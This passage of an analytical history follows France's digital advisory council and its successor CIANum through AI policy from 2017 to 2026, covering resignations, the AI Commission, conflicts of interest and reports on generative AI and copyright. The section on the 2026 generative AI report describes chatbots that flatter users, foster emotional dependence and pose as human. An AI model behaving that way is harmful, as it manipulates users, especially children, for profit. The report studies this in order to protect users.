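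News reports differ on how many people left. It seems that 29 of the 30 members resigned, Ekeland among them. Mediapart reported "scores" of resignations, which is impossible for a college of thirty. The Council later wrote only that the members had "resigned collectively", without giving a number or naming anyone who stayed.

### Whose report it was

The government had planned to announce new members in early 2018, but the Prime Minister did not name them until 29 May. Villani therefore presented his report while the Council had no working college.

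| Date | The AI strategy | The college |
|---|---|---|
| 21 March 2017 | FranceIA study delivered | Three vice-presidents in charge |
| 8 September 2017 | Villani mission begins | Two vice-presidents left |
| 4 October 2017 | Mission under way | Last vice-presidents resign |
| 11 December 2017 | Mission under way | Ekeland and 29 others take office |
| 19 December 2017 | Mission under way | 29 of the 30 resign |
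| 29 March 2018 | Villani report delivered | No working college |
| 29 May 2018 | Strategy already announced | Thirty new members named |

The college could not have discussed or approved the final report. The Council had no president or vice-president for most of the six months in which Villani's team worked. Villani, Schoenauer and the secretariat had most of the influence on the report, and it would be wrong to count it as advice from the Council's members.

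The members may still have had some indirect influence. The staff who joined Villani had spent years drafting the Council's opinions, and they brought arguments that members had helped develop, particularly about data and the auditing of algorithms. But they now worked on a mission that the Prime Minister had ordered, under a deputy from his majority, so the government could use the Council's researchers without hearing from members who might disagree.

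### The renewed college and facial recognition

Salwa Toko, the founder of an association that encourages girls to work in computing, became president of the new college, and Charles-Pierre Astolfi replaced Bonnet as secretary general. At their first plenary, on 4 July 2018, the members chose about ten subjects for the next two years. The subjects the Council announced included the environment, education, rural areas and digital public services, but not AI.

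AI did not become a priority later either. None of the referrals or self-referrals that the Council reported on for 2018–2020 was mainly about AI, although some members worked with the technology. Olivier Clatz, for example, ran a company that used AI to screen for breast cancer. Ministers probably saw less need to ask the Council about AI because the government now had a strategy and a national coordinator, Bertrand Pailhès, to carry it out, but that does not explain why the members so rarely took up the subject themselves.

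In December 2018 the Council set up a permanent group on digital technology and human security, led by Théodore Christakis, a professor of law in Grenoble. It announced the group in *Lutte contre les contenus illicites en ligne* (2018). The group focused first on illegal content and took part in an experiment on hate speech between the French authorities and Facebook. In its report on 2018, published in June 2019, the Council said that the group would also take a position on facial recognition.

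The subject was urgent because in May 2019 the government had authorised Alicem, a mobile app that used facial recognition to create an official digital identity. The Council heard from experts but never finished the work. It blamed the pandemic, which had disrupted its timetable and forced it to rush out several other reports after the first lockdown.

That is only part of the explanation, because the Council had announced the work nine months before the lockdown began. Christakis was also helping to lead its campaign against the Avia bill during that time, and the Council had few staff to support him. The CNIL, with far more staff, published its own paper on facial recognition in November 2019.

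## The AI Commission of 2023–2024 and the Council's replacement

The college that took office in early 2021 had a different idea of its job from the previous one. It had 17 appointed members, down from 30, plus four members of Parliament. Gilles Babinet, the Council's first president, and Françoise Mercadal-Delasalles, the head of the bank Crédit du Nord, co-chaired it. Its members included philosophers, anthropologists, linguists, executives, lawyers and computer scientists.

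### A step aside from regulation

In May 2021 the Council's co-presidents appeared before a parliamentary inquiry into digital sovereignty. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 72* (2021), Mercadal-Delasalles said its members wanted to take a step aside (*un pas de côté*) from the race to deploy digital tools and study how technology was changing people's relationship to knowledge, truth, institutions, society and the living world. She warned the deputies that the Council would not directly address how to regulate platforms, because the state already had experts who could do that.

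This was a large change for a body whose earlier members had spent years working on the rules for platforms, although its legal tasks had not changed.

The hearing took place fifteen days after the European Commission proposed the AI Act, the EU law that sets obligations for AI systems according to their risk. Philippe Latombe, the deputy leading the inquiry, asked the co-presidents what they thought of Europe's plans to regulate digital services, data and AI. Mercadal-Delasalles replied that regulation was obviously necessary but would never be enough, and that people also needed to learn how digital tools worked, starting in primary school. Babinet spoke mostly in a personal capacity, about investment and defence. He also disagreed with the CNIL over the Health Data Hub, and thought anyone who had weighed the risks should be able to use the largest cloud providers. The Council's FranceIA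 study had expressed much more concern about depending on them.

Given this programme, the college probably did not adopt a formal opinion on the AI Act, though the programme did not rule one out. In June 2020, another advisory body, the Commission supérieure du numérique et des postes (CSNP), which includes deputies and senators, gave its views on the European white paper that preceded the Act, as it recalled in its *Avis n° 2024-01 du 17 janvier 2024* (2024).

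In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules in the AI Act for the makers of general-purpose AI models and proposed codes of conduct instead. This is France's best-known position on the Act. Mistral, the leading French AI company, had lobbied for much the same thing.

The Council's members mostly treated AI as a question for public debate. In September 2024 one of them, the lawyer Adrien Basdevant, spoke to the AI committee of the Economic, Social and Environmental Council (CESE), an assembly of unions, employers and associations. In the CESE's *On a un besoin de débat démocratique* (2024), he called for a democratic debate on how to account for decisions made with algorithms. The two councils then held a morning of public discussion for the AI summit that France hosted in February 2025, and the Conseil national du numérique published a report on the discussion.

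### Why the government set up another body

ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and within months ministers wanted a new plan for AI. In September 2023 Prime Minister Élisabeth Borne set up the AI Commission and gave it six months. Its co-chairs were Philippe Aghion, an economist who studies innovation, and Anne Bouverot, who chaired the board of the École normale supérieure.

The Council was poorly suited to this job, partly by its own choice. Its co-presidents had told Parliament that they would leave regulation to others, and few of its members knew how to cost an industrial programme. Ministers had also become used to taking AI questions to other bodies. They had borrowed the Council's staff for the Villani mission, and in early 2023 the digital minister asked the pilot ethics committee for an opinion on generative AI. Babinet, however, sat on both the Council and the new Commission.

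| | The Council, 2021–2025 | The AI Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Any digital subject | A national plan for AI |
| Appointment | By the Prime Minister, on the digital minister's proposal | By the Prime Minister |
| Lifespan | Permanent body, two-year terms | September 2023 to March 2024 |
| Members | 17, plus four members of Parliament | 15, mostly researchers and company executives |
| Access | Attached to the digital minister | Worked for the Prime Minister and reported to the President |
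| Output | Reports, interviews and public discussions | One report with 25 costed recommendations |
| Main result on AI | Café IA | Helped set the agenda for AI spending in 2024–2025 |

The Commission's main advantage was probably that the Prime Minister had asked it one question and was waiting for the answer. It delivered its report, *IA : notre ambition pour la France*, to President Macron on 13 March 2024, and Aghion and Bouverot presented it to Parliament two weeks later. According to the Assemblée nationale, the member of Parliament who introduced them said that Medef, the main employers' federation, had discussed the proposed investment that morning.

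### From the Commission's report to decisions

The Commission wanted the state to spend about €5 billion a year on AI for five years. The government did not adopt that programme but took up several of its smaller proposals.

| Recommendation | What followed |
|---|---|
| About €5 billion a year in public money | No programme on that scale. In February 2025 Macron announced €109 billion of mostly private investment, largely for data centres |
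| A €10 billion fund for AI companies | No fund in that form. The public investment bank, Bpifrance, promised up to €10 billion by 2029 |
| Much more AI training | €400 million for nine university centres, and a target of 100,000 people trained a year |
| International funding for AI in the public interest | Current AI, a foundation launched in February 2025 with $400 million |
| Public discussion of AI throughout the country | Café IA, which the Council ran |

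The Commission was not solely responsible for these decisions. Macron had promised the university centres in June 2023, three months before the Commission was created. The €109 billion came largely from foreign investors who wanted electricity and land for data centres and would probably have invested without the Commission's report. The foundation is more clearly connected to the Commission, since Commission member Martin Tisné went on to lead it.

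Training was a sensible priority, since the first AI strategy had done little for it. But university centres mainly train specialists, and the Commission had also wanted the general public to understand AI.

The Council was responsible for that part of the work. A Café IA is an informal meeting, for example in a library, school or workplace, where people try AI tools and discuss them. Anyone can host one. The format suited the Council's members, who wanted to spread digital culture, and it required no new law and little money.

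When the government replaced the Council in 2025, it asked Babinet to expand Café IA across the country. By 2026 the programme had its own website and a map of events, which the ANCT, the state agency for regional development, recommended to the advisers who help people with digital tools. The programme's influence on policy is harder to establish, because a discussion in a library does not produce a recommendation that ministers have to consider.

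### Conflicts of interest on the Commission

Several members of the AI Commission worked for companies that could gain from its plan. Arthur Mensch ran Mistral, Yann LeCun was chief AI scientist at Meta, and Joëlle Barral worked for Google. Cédric O, who had been digital minister when the Council's 2021 college took office, was an adviser to Mistral and a shareholder.

Critics objected that these people were helping to decide how much the state should spend on their own industry. O attracted the most criticism. The authority that oversees ethics in public life had restricted his dealings with former colleagues when he left government. He said he had respected those restrictions. The Commission's defenders said that a plan for AI needed people who built AI, and that the members also included public researchers and a trade unionist, Franca Salis-Madinier.

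The defence is convincing on technical matters, such as how much computing power a laboratory needs, but less so on the size of the budget, because nearly any executive in the industry would favour more public investment. Critics made the same complaint about the Council's first members in 2011.

### Three other advisers

By 2025 the Council was competing for attention with several other bodies. One was the Economic, Social and Environmental Council (CESE), which a minister cannot abolish by decree because the Constitution provides for it. According to the CESE, its members voted on the environmental effects of AI in September 2024 and later made 32 recommendations on AI in the public interest.

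The CSNP could influence legislation more directly than the Council because its members included deputies and senators, who could propose amendments. The digital ethics committee had a narrower remit, giving opinions on subjects such as chatbots and generative AI. The Council covered more subjects than either body, but ministers did not need it for any particular one.

### The change to CIANum

Clara Chappaz, the minister for AI and digital affairs, announced the Council's replacement on 12 June 2025 at VivaTech, a technology fair in Paris. Bouverot would co-chair the new body with Guillaume Poupard, the former head of the national cybersecurity agency. According to ActuIA's *The National Council for AI and Digital Technology Takes Over from CNNum*, the government linked it to the High Commission for Strategy and Planning, along with the CESE, the ethics committee and a council of economists.

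The trade site FrenchWeb's headline described a Council buried alive and then exhumed. According to the English summary in Ground News' *CNNum Assigns Its Place to the National Council of AI and Digital* (2025), FrenchWeb called the old body "independent in the texts, fragile in fact". *Le Figaro*, as summarized on the same page, stressed the new council's place in the planning network.

The government amended the 2017 decree on 4 September 2025 and appointed the new council's members four days later. Their main tasks are the same as the old Council's, but the remit now explicitly mentions AI. *The AI and Digital Council*, published by the Conseil de l'IA et du numérique (CIANum), lists 17 members: two co-chairs, eight experts, two deputies, two senators and one person each from the CESE, the economists' council and the ethics committee. The experts include Gabriel Hubert, who co-founded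 a company that sells AI agents, and Marie Cohen-Skalli, who co-directs a charity that helps people get online.

The new rules answer some of the old criticisms:

| Criticism of the Council | CIANum's rules | Answered? |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap with other bodies | Three of them have a seat | Partly |
| Conflicts of interest | Members publish their interests and can withdraw from work | Largely, on paper |
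| Members may hope for reappointment | Two-year terms, renewable once | Only after the first term |
| Staff depend on a ministry | The Directorate General for Enterprises, part of the economy ministry, hosts the secretariat | No |
| Ministers can steer the work | The yearly programme takes account of the minister's priorities | No, and the link is now explicit |
| The government need not consult it | The government "may" consult it | No |

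The rules on interests are the clearest improvement. The charter of the Conseil de l'IA et du numérique applies them to outside experts as well as members. The charter requires only one plenary a year, whereas the old Council held them monthly, though the new council promises on its website to hold at least three meetings. The charter's adoption date is blank, so it may still be a draft.

The charter allows the co-chairs to ask a member to withdraw if they consider that person's professional, activist or voluntary work incompatible with membership. This gives them a power that the minister used informally in 2017 in the case of Rokhaya Diallo. The clause could help with real conflicts of interest, but activism is not one, and the charter does not explain when activism would disqualify a member.

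Before her appointment, Bouverot had led the AI Commission and then served as the President's envoy for the 2025 summit. Ministers are therefore more likely to listen to her, but CIANum may have to judge policies that she helped to design.

### What CIANum has published

CIANum began by asking the public what it should study, and 6,122 people took part between December 2025 and January 2026. When asked to choose three economic priorities, 61% picked dependence on companies from outside Europe and 54% picked changes in work, according to the Direction interministérielle de la transformation publique's *Conseil de l’intelligence artificielle et du numérique*. Participants also wanted CIANum to publish all its reports and stay independent of politicians and companies. Managers and professionals made up 45% of participants and manual workers only 0.4%, so the group was not representative of the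 French population.

*Small agents, big questions*, the first note on AI agents from the Conseil de l'IA et du numérique (CIANum), was mostly educational. It set out to define agents, which are software that carries out tasks as well as answering questions, and to explain how they worked, leaving harder questions to later notes. It described agents as a gradual development in software, not a single technological break. The note was a useful introduction but gave ministers little to act on.

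The note on digital commons, also from 2026, was more practical. Digital commons are software, data and standards that a community maintains and anyone can use. CIANum wanted a "Digital Commons Factory" to map the foreign technology France depended on and organise the development of open alternatives. Public bodies would then buy these alternatives, ActuIA reported. Ariane, a new state authority for AI and digital systems, would manage a fund for these projects.

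The government created Ariane by decree, according to Telecompaper's *French govt establishes new authority for AI and digital systems*. CIANum cannot claim it as a success, because its note already treated the authority as a settled plan. The working group behind the note also shows the limits of declaring interests. It included Poupard, by then an executive at Orange, and Sébastien Soriano, head of the national mapping agency. Orange sells cloud services and could benefit from a policy of buying European. Both men knew the subject well, but their employers are relevant when reading the note.

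Ministers were also building up their own AI staff, and in June 2026 the economy ministry gained a directorate for AI and digital affairs to lead the strategy. Delpech (2026), in *Création de la « Direction de l’intelligence artificielle et du numérique »*, an opinion piece for the free-market site Contrepoints, mocked it as one more structure in a ministry that never really closes any. The complaint is partly about style, but a ministry with its own AI directorate has less need of a small council.

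### The report on generative AI

CIANum's most prominent work so far began with a referral on 20 February 2026, when Anne Le Hénanff, Chappaz's successor, asked it to set up a commission on the risks of generative AI for the public, especially children. CIANum had already named child protection online as a priority in its *Note d'intention*, where it also promised to contribute to the President's work on technology and democracy.

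Nine experts held 55 hearings and made 18 recommendations. Two psychiatrists, Amine Benyamina and Raphaël Gaillard, chaired the group with the AI researcher Serena Villata. Only Villata and Cohen-Skalli belonged to CIANum's college. Five CIANum staff also worked on the report, according to the Élysée. As with the Villani mission, the secretariat supported a report written mainly by people outside the college, but this time CIANum set up the group and published the report itself.

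The experts worried that people would hand over too much of their thinking to AI and become emotionally dependent on chatbots that flatter them. They also warned that companies could make money from users' thought processes as well as their attention. In the Conseil de l'IA et du numérique's *Protéger sans empêcher*, they cite a 55% reduction in "cognitive amplitude" when people write with a chatbot. This figure comes from a small MIT experiment that measured brain activity while people wrote essays, so it is weak evidence of lasting effects. The case for protecting children from manipulative design does not depend on this figure.

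The group recommended independent tests of generative AI systems before and after they go on sale, and access for regulators and approved researchers to data on how companies train models and make money from them. It also wanted stronger filters for minors, limits on flattery and on chatbots that pose as human, and tougher action against sexual deepfakes, according to Blick's *L'IA vous flatte pour monétiser votre cerveau, selon un psychiatre* (2026). France could fund better education by itself, but it would have much more trouble requiring tests before sale, because EU law largely governs access to the European market.

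Macron received the report on 10 November 2026. The Élysée's statement, *Remise du rapport de la Commission d'experts « IA générative et vulnérabilités »* (2026), presented it as a continuation of work that he had begun more than a year earlier. *Chatbots, jouets connectés* (Loupia, 2026) says that in an interview with *Les Échos* reported that morning, he called for a ban on uses of AI that put children at risk. His comment is a sign of political interest, but he made it before the official handover and not in reply to the 18 recommendations. The government does not seem to have replied in detail by early December.

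Two weeks later, CIANum published a note on AI and copyright. According to *IA et droit d'auteur* (Burnod, 2026), CIANum argued that the law did not yet both give AI companies legal certainty and protect creative work, and it set out steps towards a market in licences. Parliament was already considering a bill on the subject from Senator Laure Darcos. Technology companies had warned that some models, which they did not name, might become unavailable in France if the bill passed, according to *Les Français privés de certaines IA ?* (Boero, 2026).

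The Assemblée nationale had scheduled its debate on the bill for 19 November, five days before the press reported on CIANum's note. The note came too late to prepare deputies for that debate, but it could still help with later stages of the bill or with negotiations in Brussels.
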